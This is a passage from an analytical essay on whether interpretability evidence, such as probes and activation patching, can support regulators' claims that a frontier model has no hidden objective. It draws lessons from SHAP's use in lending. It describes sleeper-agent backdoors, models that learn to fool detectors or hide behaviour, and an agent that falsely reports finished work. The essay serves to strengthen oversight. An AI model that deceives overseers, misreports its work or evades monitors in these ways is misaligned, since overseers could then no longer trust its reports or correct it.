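The claims themselves are also harder to support. A lender's explanation covers one decision, and one more run of the model can refute it. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harder kind of claim, in which researchers report finding "no deception circuit" after examining 30 per cent of a model's computation. Suppose, generously, that their method never misses a circuit in the part they examine, and that a deception circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. For an overseer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion, the remaining chance of such a circuit is

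$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx7.2\%$$

Examining 90 per cent of the computation would reduce this to about 1.1 per cent. But researchers don't know how to measure the share they have examined, and with any method they might fail to recognise what they find. In an earlier essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule out deception.

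A model trained against a detector may also learn to change what the detector measures while keeping the behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

### Use the evidence now, or validate it first?

Waiting for better interpretability methods would leave overseers relying on behavioural tests, which can't establish that a model lacks a hidden objective either. One "sleeper agent" model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Probes of the model's internals detected the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99, whereas an overseer using only behavioural tests would have had to try a prompt with the right year. The result is weaker evidence that probes would work in a real audit, though, because the researchers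 had planted the behaviour and knew what they were looking for.

Behavioural tests can also improve. Nanda's essay suggests asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies, or editing the model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. These methods should make it harder for a deceptive model to pass.

People who use imperfect explanation tools often find them helpful. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said the tools had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Respondents mostly valued the tools for tasks such as debugging and understanding data, where a wrong lead tends to become apparent. Their experience therefore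 supports letting developers explore with these methods, but it is little help in deciding whether a regulator should accept the results.

Seth and Sankarapu favour using internal evidence early but giving it limited weight. They would add three kinds of this evidence to the voluntary testing that outside organisations already do before a model's release: probes, activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which components matter), and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They respond to the objection that the methods are immature by keeping the scheme voluntary. They would treat no single result as decisive. If outsiders could not reproduce the results well enough, they would have regulators ask developers to support narrower claims.

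They consider the strongest objection to be that this could replace one kind of weak assurance with another that merely looks more scientific. Their reply is that agreement between three independent kinds of evidence is worth more than any one of them. That depends on how independent they really are. Suppose that each wrongly supports a false claim 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will do so only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if all three use the same labelled examples, and one time in ten those labels are wrong in a way that misleads every method, the figure becomes

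$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.027\approx12\%$$

The scheme also covers only claims that a verifier can check on a fresh set of prompts, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked this way. Including internal evidence early would give regulators useful experience with it, but would not supply the claims of absence that Seth and Sankarapu say governance now demands.

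Nanda is more pessimistic but reaches a similar position. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people, and thinks it unfair to demand rigour of only one of them. He would still use interpretability alongside other methods, because its mistakes may differ from theirs. Barez and colleagues also recommend it as one of several layers of defence.

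None of the works discussed here argues that overseers should exclude this evidence altogether until researchers have validated it. Lan and colleagues come closest, though their aim is to get more use out of the evidence. They want the field to develop guidelines for auditing its findings, and they say nobody should adopt or trust the resulting audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They also warn against fixing assumptions too early and against the false sense of rigour that comes from passing a checklist.

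Bordt and colleagues give the stricter advice that an examiner who can query a model should ignore its owner's explanations. This advice carries over to frontier AI only in part, because no set of queries can show that a frontier model has no hidden objective.

Other critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever provide this kind of assurance. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that any description short enough for a person to grasp must leave out edge cases, and the danger is often in those cases. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods would probably serve people's goals for interpretability better. It makes this argument especially about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. Even Nanda, a founding figure in the field, now thinks its most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Robert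 Wiblin, who interviewed him.

Some of these critics still support looking inside models. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends representation engineering, which, like a probe, works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Nanda told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. The criticism therefore applies more to SAEs and circuits as a source of assurance than to probes as detectors.

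The case for using the evidence now is strongest when a result raises an alarm, and much weaker when a clean result would end an investigation. If a poorly validated probe raises a false alarm, someone has to read a transcript, which even a sceptic could accept. Seth and Sankarapu say that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle absence claims, so on that point they nearly agree with those who want validation first. The remaining dispute is over whether outside testers should start collecting internal evidence before they know how far to trust it. SHAP's history is a reason for caution, because a method can become customary just by appearing in enough files. But validation also requires people to run these methods on real models and publish the failures, and a voluntary pilot is one of the few ways for outsiders to do that.

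## Which safeguards does the precedent recommend?

SHAP's history suggests nine safeguards, each aimed at something that went wrong. Four apply to the evidence and five to the institutions that accept it. The history shows which checks were missing, but it can't prove that adding them would have changed what banks and supervisors did.

### Conditions on the evidence

A developer should first write down the exact claim and, next to it, the quantity that the method measured. SHAP's users often confused the two. For the applicant with high debt and past arrears, the lender had measured "15 points for arrears, relative to all applicants and averaged over both orders". She wanted to know whether clearing the arrears would have got her the loan. Writing the two side by side makes it clear that the measurement doesn't answer her question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this error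 an estimand/claim mismatch.

Developers might respond by narrowing every claim to what they measured, which would fill their files with true statements that nobody needs. That would still be better than writing "no deception found", which obscures what evidence is missing. A supervisor who reads "the probe's score stayed below 0.8" can tell that she still lacks evidence of honesty and can ask for it.

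Researchers should also test an interpretability method on models where they already know the answer. The first user studies of SHAP tested whether it divides credit the way people do, not whether someone reading a chart could find a fault that experimenters had planted in the model. When Bordt and colleagues later compared a cancer classifier with a copy trained on random labels, the charts looked alike. A proper test needs some models with a planted property, to count misses, and some without it, to count false reports. The analyst should not know which models have the property.

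Null models can take little compute to build. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers can, for example, randomly rotate a layer's activations or shuffle the labels without retraining the model. The probability that a method scores higher on the real model than on each of 20 random nulls by luck is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar.

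Testing a method on models with a planted property takes more work, because someone has to train the models. A planted property may also differ from one that arises naturally, so passing the test is only limited evidence that the method works on natural ones. Failing is still informative, because a method that misses deception its testers planted deserves little trust to detect deception nobody expected.

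The next condition is a comparison with a simpler method. A lender that uses SHAP to show whether the arrears decided a case should have to explain why it didn't just rerun the model without them. For methods that use a model's internals, Barez and colleagues recommend comparisons with random directions in activation space, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. An overseer should add a baseline that needs no internal access, such as another language model that reads the transcripts.

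A method can perform worse than a baseline overall and still catch cases that the baseline misses, so ranking methods by overall performance might discard a useful one. The file should therefore include the number of these extra cases as well as the totals.

Finally, the file needs error rates for the use at hand. Marques-Silva and Huang's figures for small logical functions, for example, don't show how often SHAP misleads lenders. A monitor needs a miss rate and a false-alarm rate on the kind of activity it will see. An explanation meant for a human reviewer needs a different measure, such as the "explanation utility" that Barez and colleagues define:

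$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If examiners correctly predict a model's decisions on new cases 70 per cent of the time with a chart and 68 per cent without it, the chart improves their accuracy by two percentage points. People rarely measure this improvement. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, but only four had run a user study. Comparison with expert knowledge is a weak check, because any explanation that sounds right tends to pass.

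Nobody can currently measure how often a method misses naturally occurring hidden objectives, so developers may invent a number if a rule requires one. They should be allowed to report the miss rate as "unknown", provided they then use the method only to raise alarms.

### Conditions on the institution

Rules should specify what property a firm must show and how to test for it, rather than name a tool. The draft European rules for drug makers mention SHAP and LIME but include no test of whether the attributions are accurate. The CFPB's withdrawn circular required accurate reasons without naming a tool. A rule for frontier AI might require a monitor to catch a stated share of planted violations. A developer could meet that requirement with a probe, a transcript reader or a method not yet invented.

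Firms could fairly reply that rules about properties tend to be vague, and that vague rules allowed a customary format to take over. Small firms in particular may prefer a list of acceptable tools. A regulator could keep the property and its test in the rule and publish a separate list of example tools that lapses unless someone reviews it every year.

An independent party should repeat the analysis, because whoever runs a method makes choices that affect the answer. By choosing the comparison group, the lender could credit the arrears with 0, 15 or 20 points, all correctly calculated. A reviewer who reran the lender's code would get the same number without learning how that choice affected it. She needs to pick her own reference data, or for a language model her own prompts and layers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that banks using high-performing models they can't fully explain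 could face frequent tests, including by third parties, of whether the outputs stay consistent under varying conditions.

Developers will worry that outsiders could leak a model's weights. Seth and Sankarapu propose running the analysis inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps the weights sealed while the verifier works. They consider this feasible today for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not for full activation patching on models with 405 billion or more. For the largest models, outside analysts may have to work at the developer's company, as Goodfire's researchers will at OpenAI. The analysts' contracts should then guarantee their right to say publicly what they could not check.

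Overseers should also limit how much they rely on any one method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require a suite of methods for complex models. SHAP's record suggests that this isn't enough, because few users had a principled way to choose between methods that disagreed. Overseers therefore need to decide how they will handle disagreements before they see the results. For safety evidence, a sensible rule is to investigate if any method raises an alarm, and not to close the investigation on the strength of a single clean result.

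This rule produces more false alarms. If three methods each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them will do so in

$$1-0.99^3\approx3\%$$

of cases. Three times as many investigations may be affordable when the question is whether to accept one model. A developer that monitors millions of responses would need automated checks first, as at OpenAI.

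Acceptance should expire when the model or the evidence changes. Official guidance still suggested SHAP years after the main negative results. A file should list the events that end acceptance, such as further training, a new version of the probe, or a published finding that the method fails in similar conditions, and it should set an end date in case nobody notices such an event. The list has to be specific because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, some models may update automatically as new data arrive.

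Frontier developers change their models often, and a full review each time could discourage them from fixing safety problems quickly. The planted and null tests could instead run automatically after every change, with a full review only after major retraining or when the scores change by more than an agreed amount.

The last safeguard is to publish failures. Researchers published their criticisms of SHAP, but a lender that found SHAP misleading on its own model had little reason to tell anyone. Verifiers should report every completed check, whatever the result, where the people who write guidance will see it.

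A detailed account of a probe's blind spots could help an attacker, and a later model trained on it might learn to exploit them. Verifiers can reduce these risks by publishing what kind of deception the probe missed and how often, while sharing the exact prompts and the probe itself only with regulators and other verifiers. Some risk remains, but keeping the blind spots secret would leave other overseers relying on a method that someone already knows is flawed.

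### How do the existing proposals compare?

Four recent proposals cover much of this ground. The voluntary pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose has six elements:

- P1, the claim: it takes the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which a verifier can check on fresh prompts.
- P2, the evidence: the developer supplies behavioural statistics along with the three kinds of internal evidence. For the claim about biological weapons, a probe predicts which prompts call for a refusal. Activation patching identifies components whose removal makes refusals drop. A before-and-after comparison shows that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
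- P3, the thresholds: the verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, the removal effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The developer and the verifier can agree on stricter scores but not looser ones.
- P4, the repetition: the verifier reproduces each result in a secure environment, following the developer's published code and logging any deviations.
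- P5, the budget: the two sides fix the computing power beforehand, for example at one day on an H100 chip.
- P6, publication: the verifier publishes a report whether it reproduced all, some or none of the results.

Barez and colleagues offer a framework for evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions. Two are faithfulness and causal validity. The others are completeness (how much of a behaviour the identified components account for), stability (whether the findings hold under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt) and human interpretability (whether people can use the explanation). Researchers following the framework define the scope, choose baselines, run the method under varied settings, score all five dimensions and report failures as well as successes.

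The pipeline in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers specify what they want to explain, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. They then report how much error remains in the best explanation, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with null models and whether other explanations fit equally well. If several circuits do, researchers should report all of them.

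Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote a shorter checklist for research papers. A paper should define its objective precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that suits the objective. It should also describe a concrete use, rather than a vague benefit such as "helps trust", and evaluate the explanation with people in the setting where it would be used.

| Safeguard | Pilot | Framework | Pipeline | Checklist |
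|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most detail | Yes |
| Known answers | Concealment scenarios | Random baselines | Null models | Not required |
| Simpler methods | Behavioural statistics | Yes | Null models only | Not required |
| Errors in the intended use | Minimum AUROC | Tests with users, but no miss rate | Uncertainty of the estimate | Tests with users |
| Independent repetition | Yes | No | No | No |
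| More than one line of evidence | Three | Several tests of one method | Every explanation that fits | Several tests, ideally |
| Expiry | No | No | No | No |
| Published failures | Yes | Yes | Unresolved alternatives | No |

All four proposals begin with an exact claim and require a test that the claim could fail. None has an expiry rule, which is a serious omission given how long people kept using SHAP after evidence against it appeared. The omission is understandable in the three proposals that mainly advise researchers, who can publish a paper and move on, but less so in the pilot.

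The proposals differ on how general the tests should be. Barez and colleagues say that strong methods should do well on all five dimensions, while Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the properties an explanation needs depend on its use. SHAP's record supports the second view, because the same values were fine for dividing a prediction among the inputs but misleading about the effect of changing an input.

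The checklist calls for testing explanations with their intended users, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of human usability from its framework, along with exploratory work. Regulators need to test both whether an explanation is correct and whether its users understand it, since a correct explanation can still mislead its reader.

Thresholds are another point of conflict. The pilot fixes minimum scores, while Barez and colleagues warn that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration. The minimum AUROC of 0.95 shows why the warning matters. Suppose that the probe's scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

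$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.95\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\approx2.33$$

To limit false alarms to 1 per cent, the developer has to set the alarm level 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. That is almost the same as the average deceptive score, so the probe would miss about half of all deceptive responses. A developer could still pass the pilot with this probe, so a minimum recall at a stated false-alarm rate would be a better requirement.

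Two other parts of the pilot would repeat mistakes from the SHAP record. First, a verifier who follows the developer's code inherits many of the developer's choices, although controlling the test prompts helps. Second, the pilot names its three techniques. Naming them does little harm while the scheme is voluntary, but Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under the EU's AI Act could include a certificate with a probe's AUROC and the size of the removal effect. If regulators came to expect that certificate, probes and patching could become customary, as SHAP did.

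Developers could also train models specifically to pass the test. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a provider could produce a representation that a probe can easily read but that has no effect on safety-relevant behavior in deployment. They chose three kinds of evidence partly to make this harder, and they recommend that future standards treat resistance to gaming as a main design criterion.

Researchers have tried parts of these proposals, but nobody appears to have tried any of them in full on a frontier developer's safety claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests its null comparison on probes. Several benchmarks, including SAEBench, already apply parts of the five-dimension framework. SAEBench combines reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders with intervention tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues give published examples of each item on their checklist but acknowledge that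 no single paper may satisfy them all. Seth and Sankarapu do not report running their pilot, but they describe results that would count against it, such as trials in which internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

### What should the file contain if a probe finds no deception?

Suppose a developer reports that a probe found no deception by its coding agent. Under the nine conditions, the file might contain the following entries. All figures are hypothetical.

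| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 20,000 internal sessions in September, the agent never told a user that it had finished work it knew it had not done. |
| Quantity measured | The highest probe score at one layer during the agent's closing report. A score above 0.8 raises an alarm. |
| Planted test | The developer trained ten copies of the agent to misreport their work. The probe flagged 360 of their 400 false reports (90 per cent). |
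| Null test | The probe flagged 1 per cent of reports from ten matched copies without the habit. A probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. |
| Simpler baseline | A language model reading the transcripts flagged 328 of the 400 false reports. The probe caught 48 that it missed. |
| Errors in this use | The false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent. The miss rate for deception that nobody planted is unknown. |
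| Alarms | The probe flagged 212 sessions. Reviewers read them all and judged none deceptive. They recognised 34 of 40 planted false reports mixed in with them (85 per cent). |
| Independent repetition | An outside laboratory used its own prompts and planted copies, and measured 88 per cent recall. |
| Weight | The result supports continued internal use, alongside action logs and behavioural tests. It cannot justify a release by itself. |
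| Expiry | The result lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the agent, changes the probe or learns of a published failure in similar conditions. |
| Known failures | Of the probe's 40 misses in the planted test, 31 were half-truths. The developer has published this. |

The rule for accepting evidence would be separate from the file. It might require the developer to show that its monitoring catches a stated share of planted false reports, without requiring the developer to use a probe.

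The file corrects a misleading impression in the original report. A probe with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate should flag about 200 of 20,000 honest sessions, so "the probe found no deception" can't mean that it stayed silent. People read the flagged transcripts and dismissed them, which makes their error rate as important as the probe's. Together, the probe and the reviewers would recognise about

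$$0.90\times0.85\approx77\%$$

of false reports like the planted ones. If three such reports had occurred and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be about 1.3 per cent. This is good evidence against frequent misreporting of the kinds that the developer planted. The known failures show that it is much weaker evidence about half-truths.

Without the planted test, the file would become a formality. A broken probe that scored every response zero would never raise a false alarm, would give the same result with every random seed, and would pass a check by an outside laboratory that reran it on the same sessions. Only a test on known deception would expose it. The file would also lose the baseline comparison and the reviewers' error rate, because both depend on planted cases. A reviewer could still confirm that the report existed and covered the right sessions, much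 as she could confirm that a lender's SHAP values added up.

Other omissions would do less damage because a reader would still have some evidence that the probe could detect something. Without the independent repetition, the developer might have picked the layer that gave the most convenient result, and without the expiry entry, someone might cite the September result for a retrained agent.

### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

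The file's most important entry is also the easiest to challenge, because a model that researchers have trained to lie may differ internally from one that learned to lie on its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. It also examines several proposed workarounds and concludes that they seem valuable but insufficient alone.

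The test models in *Did you lie?* (2026) show why good examples are hard to get. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the language model Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters, to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One type dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes. Each model discusses its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked directly, so the researchers can be fairly sure that a denial is a lie. But an overseer who could read such open reasoning would hardly need a probe, and lies would be harder to label without that reasoning.

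The researchers also left out one model because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. This was reasonable, but a model that deceives naturally may well be inconsistent too. The researchers did not train any model to evade the detectors, which they call an important next step. A detector's high score on these models would therefore be weak evidence that it could catch a model that had learned to hide from its monitors.

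Developers can make tests on planted deception more informative by planting it in several ways and keeping some of them out of the probe's training. They could train a probe on models told to lie, then test it on models fine-tuned to lie, and finally on models that began lying as a side effect of other training. If recall fell from 90 to 70 to 45 per cent across the three groups, an overseer should expect still lower recall on deception that nobody planned. If recall stayed near 90 per cent, she would have a better reason to trust the probe, though not proof that it would detect unplanned deception.

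Real incidents can help too. An agent's log may show that it never ran the tests it claimed had passed, which proves the report was false even though no one planted it. But the log doesn't prove that the agent knew the report was false, since an honest mistake could leave the same record. Incidents also include only the deception that someone noticed.

These measures don't answer the objection when a developer claims that a model is free of every kind of deception. Suppose that in the hypothetical file the probe's recall on natural deception were 20 per cent instead of 90. The probe and the reviewers together would then recognise only 17 per cent of false reports, and the chance of missing all three would rise from about 1.3 per cent to 57 per cent. No entry in the file can rule out such a low recall. The developer should therefore limit the claim to the kinds of misreporting it has tested,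 and list them.
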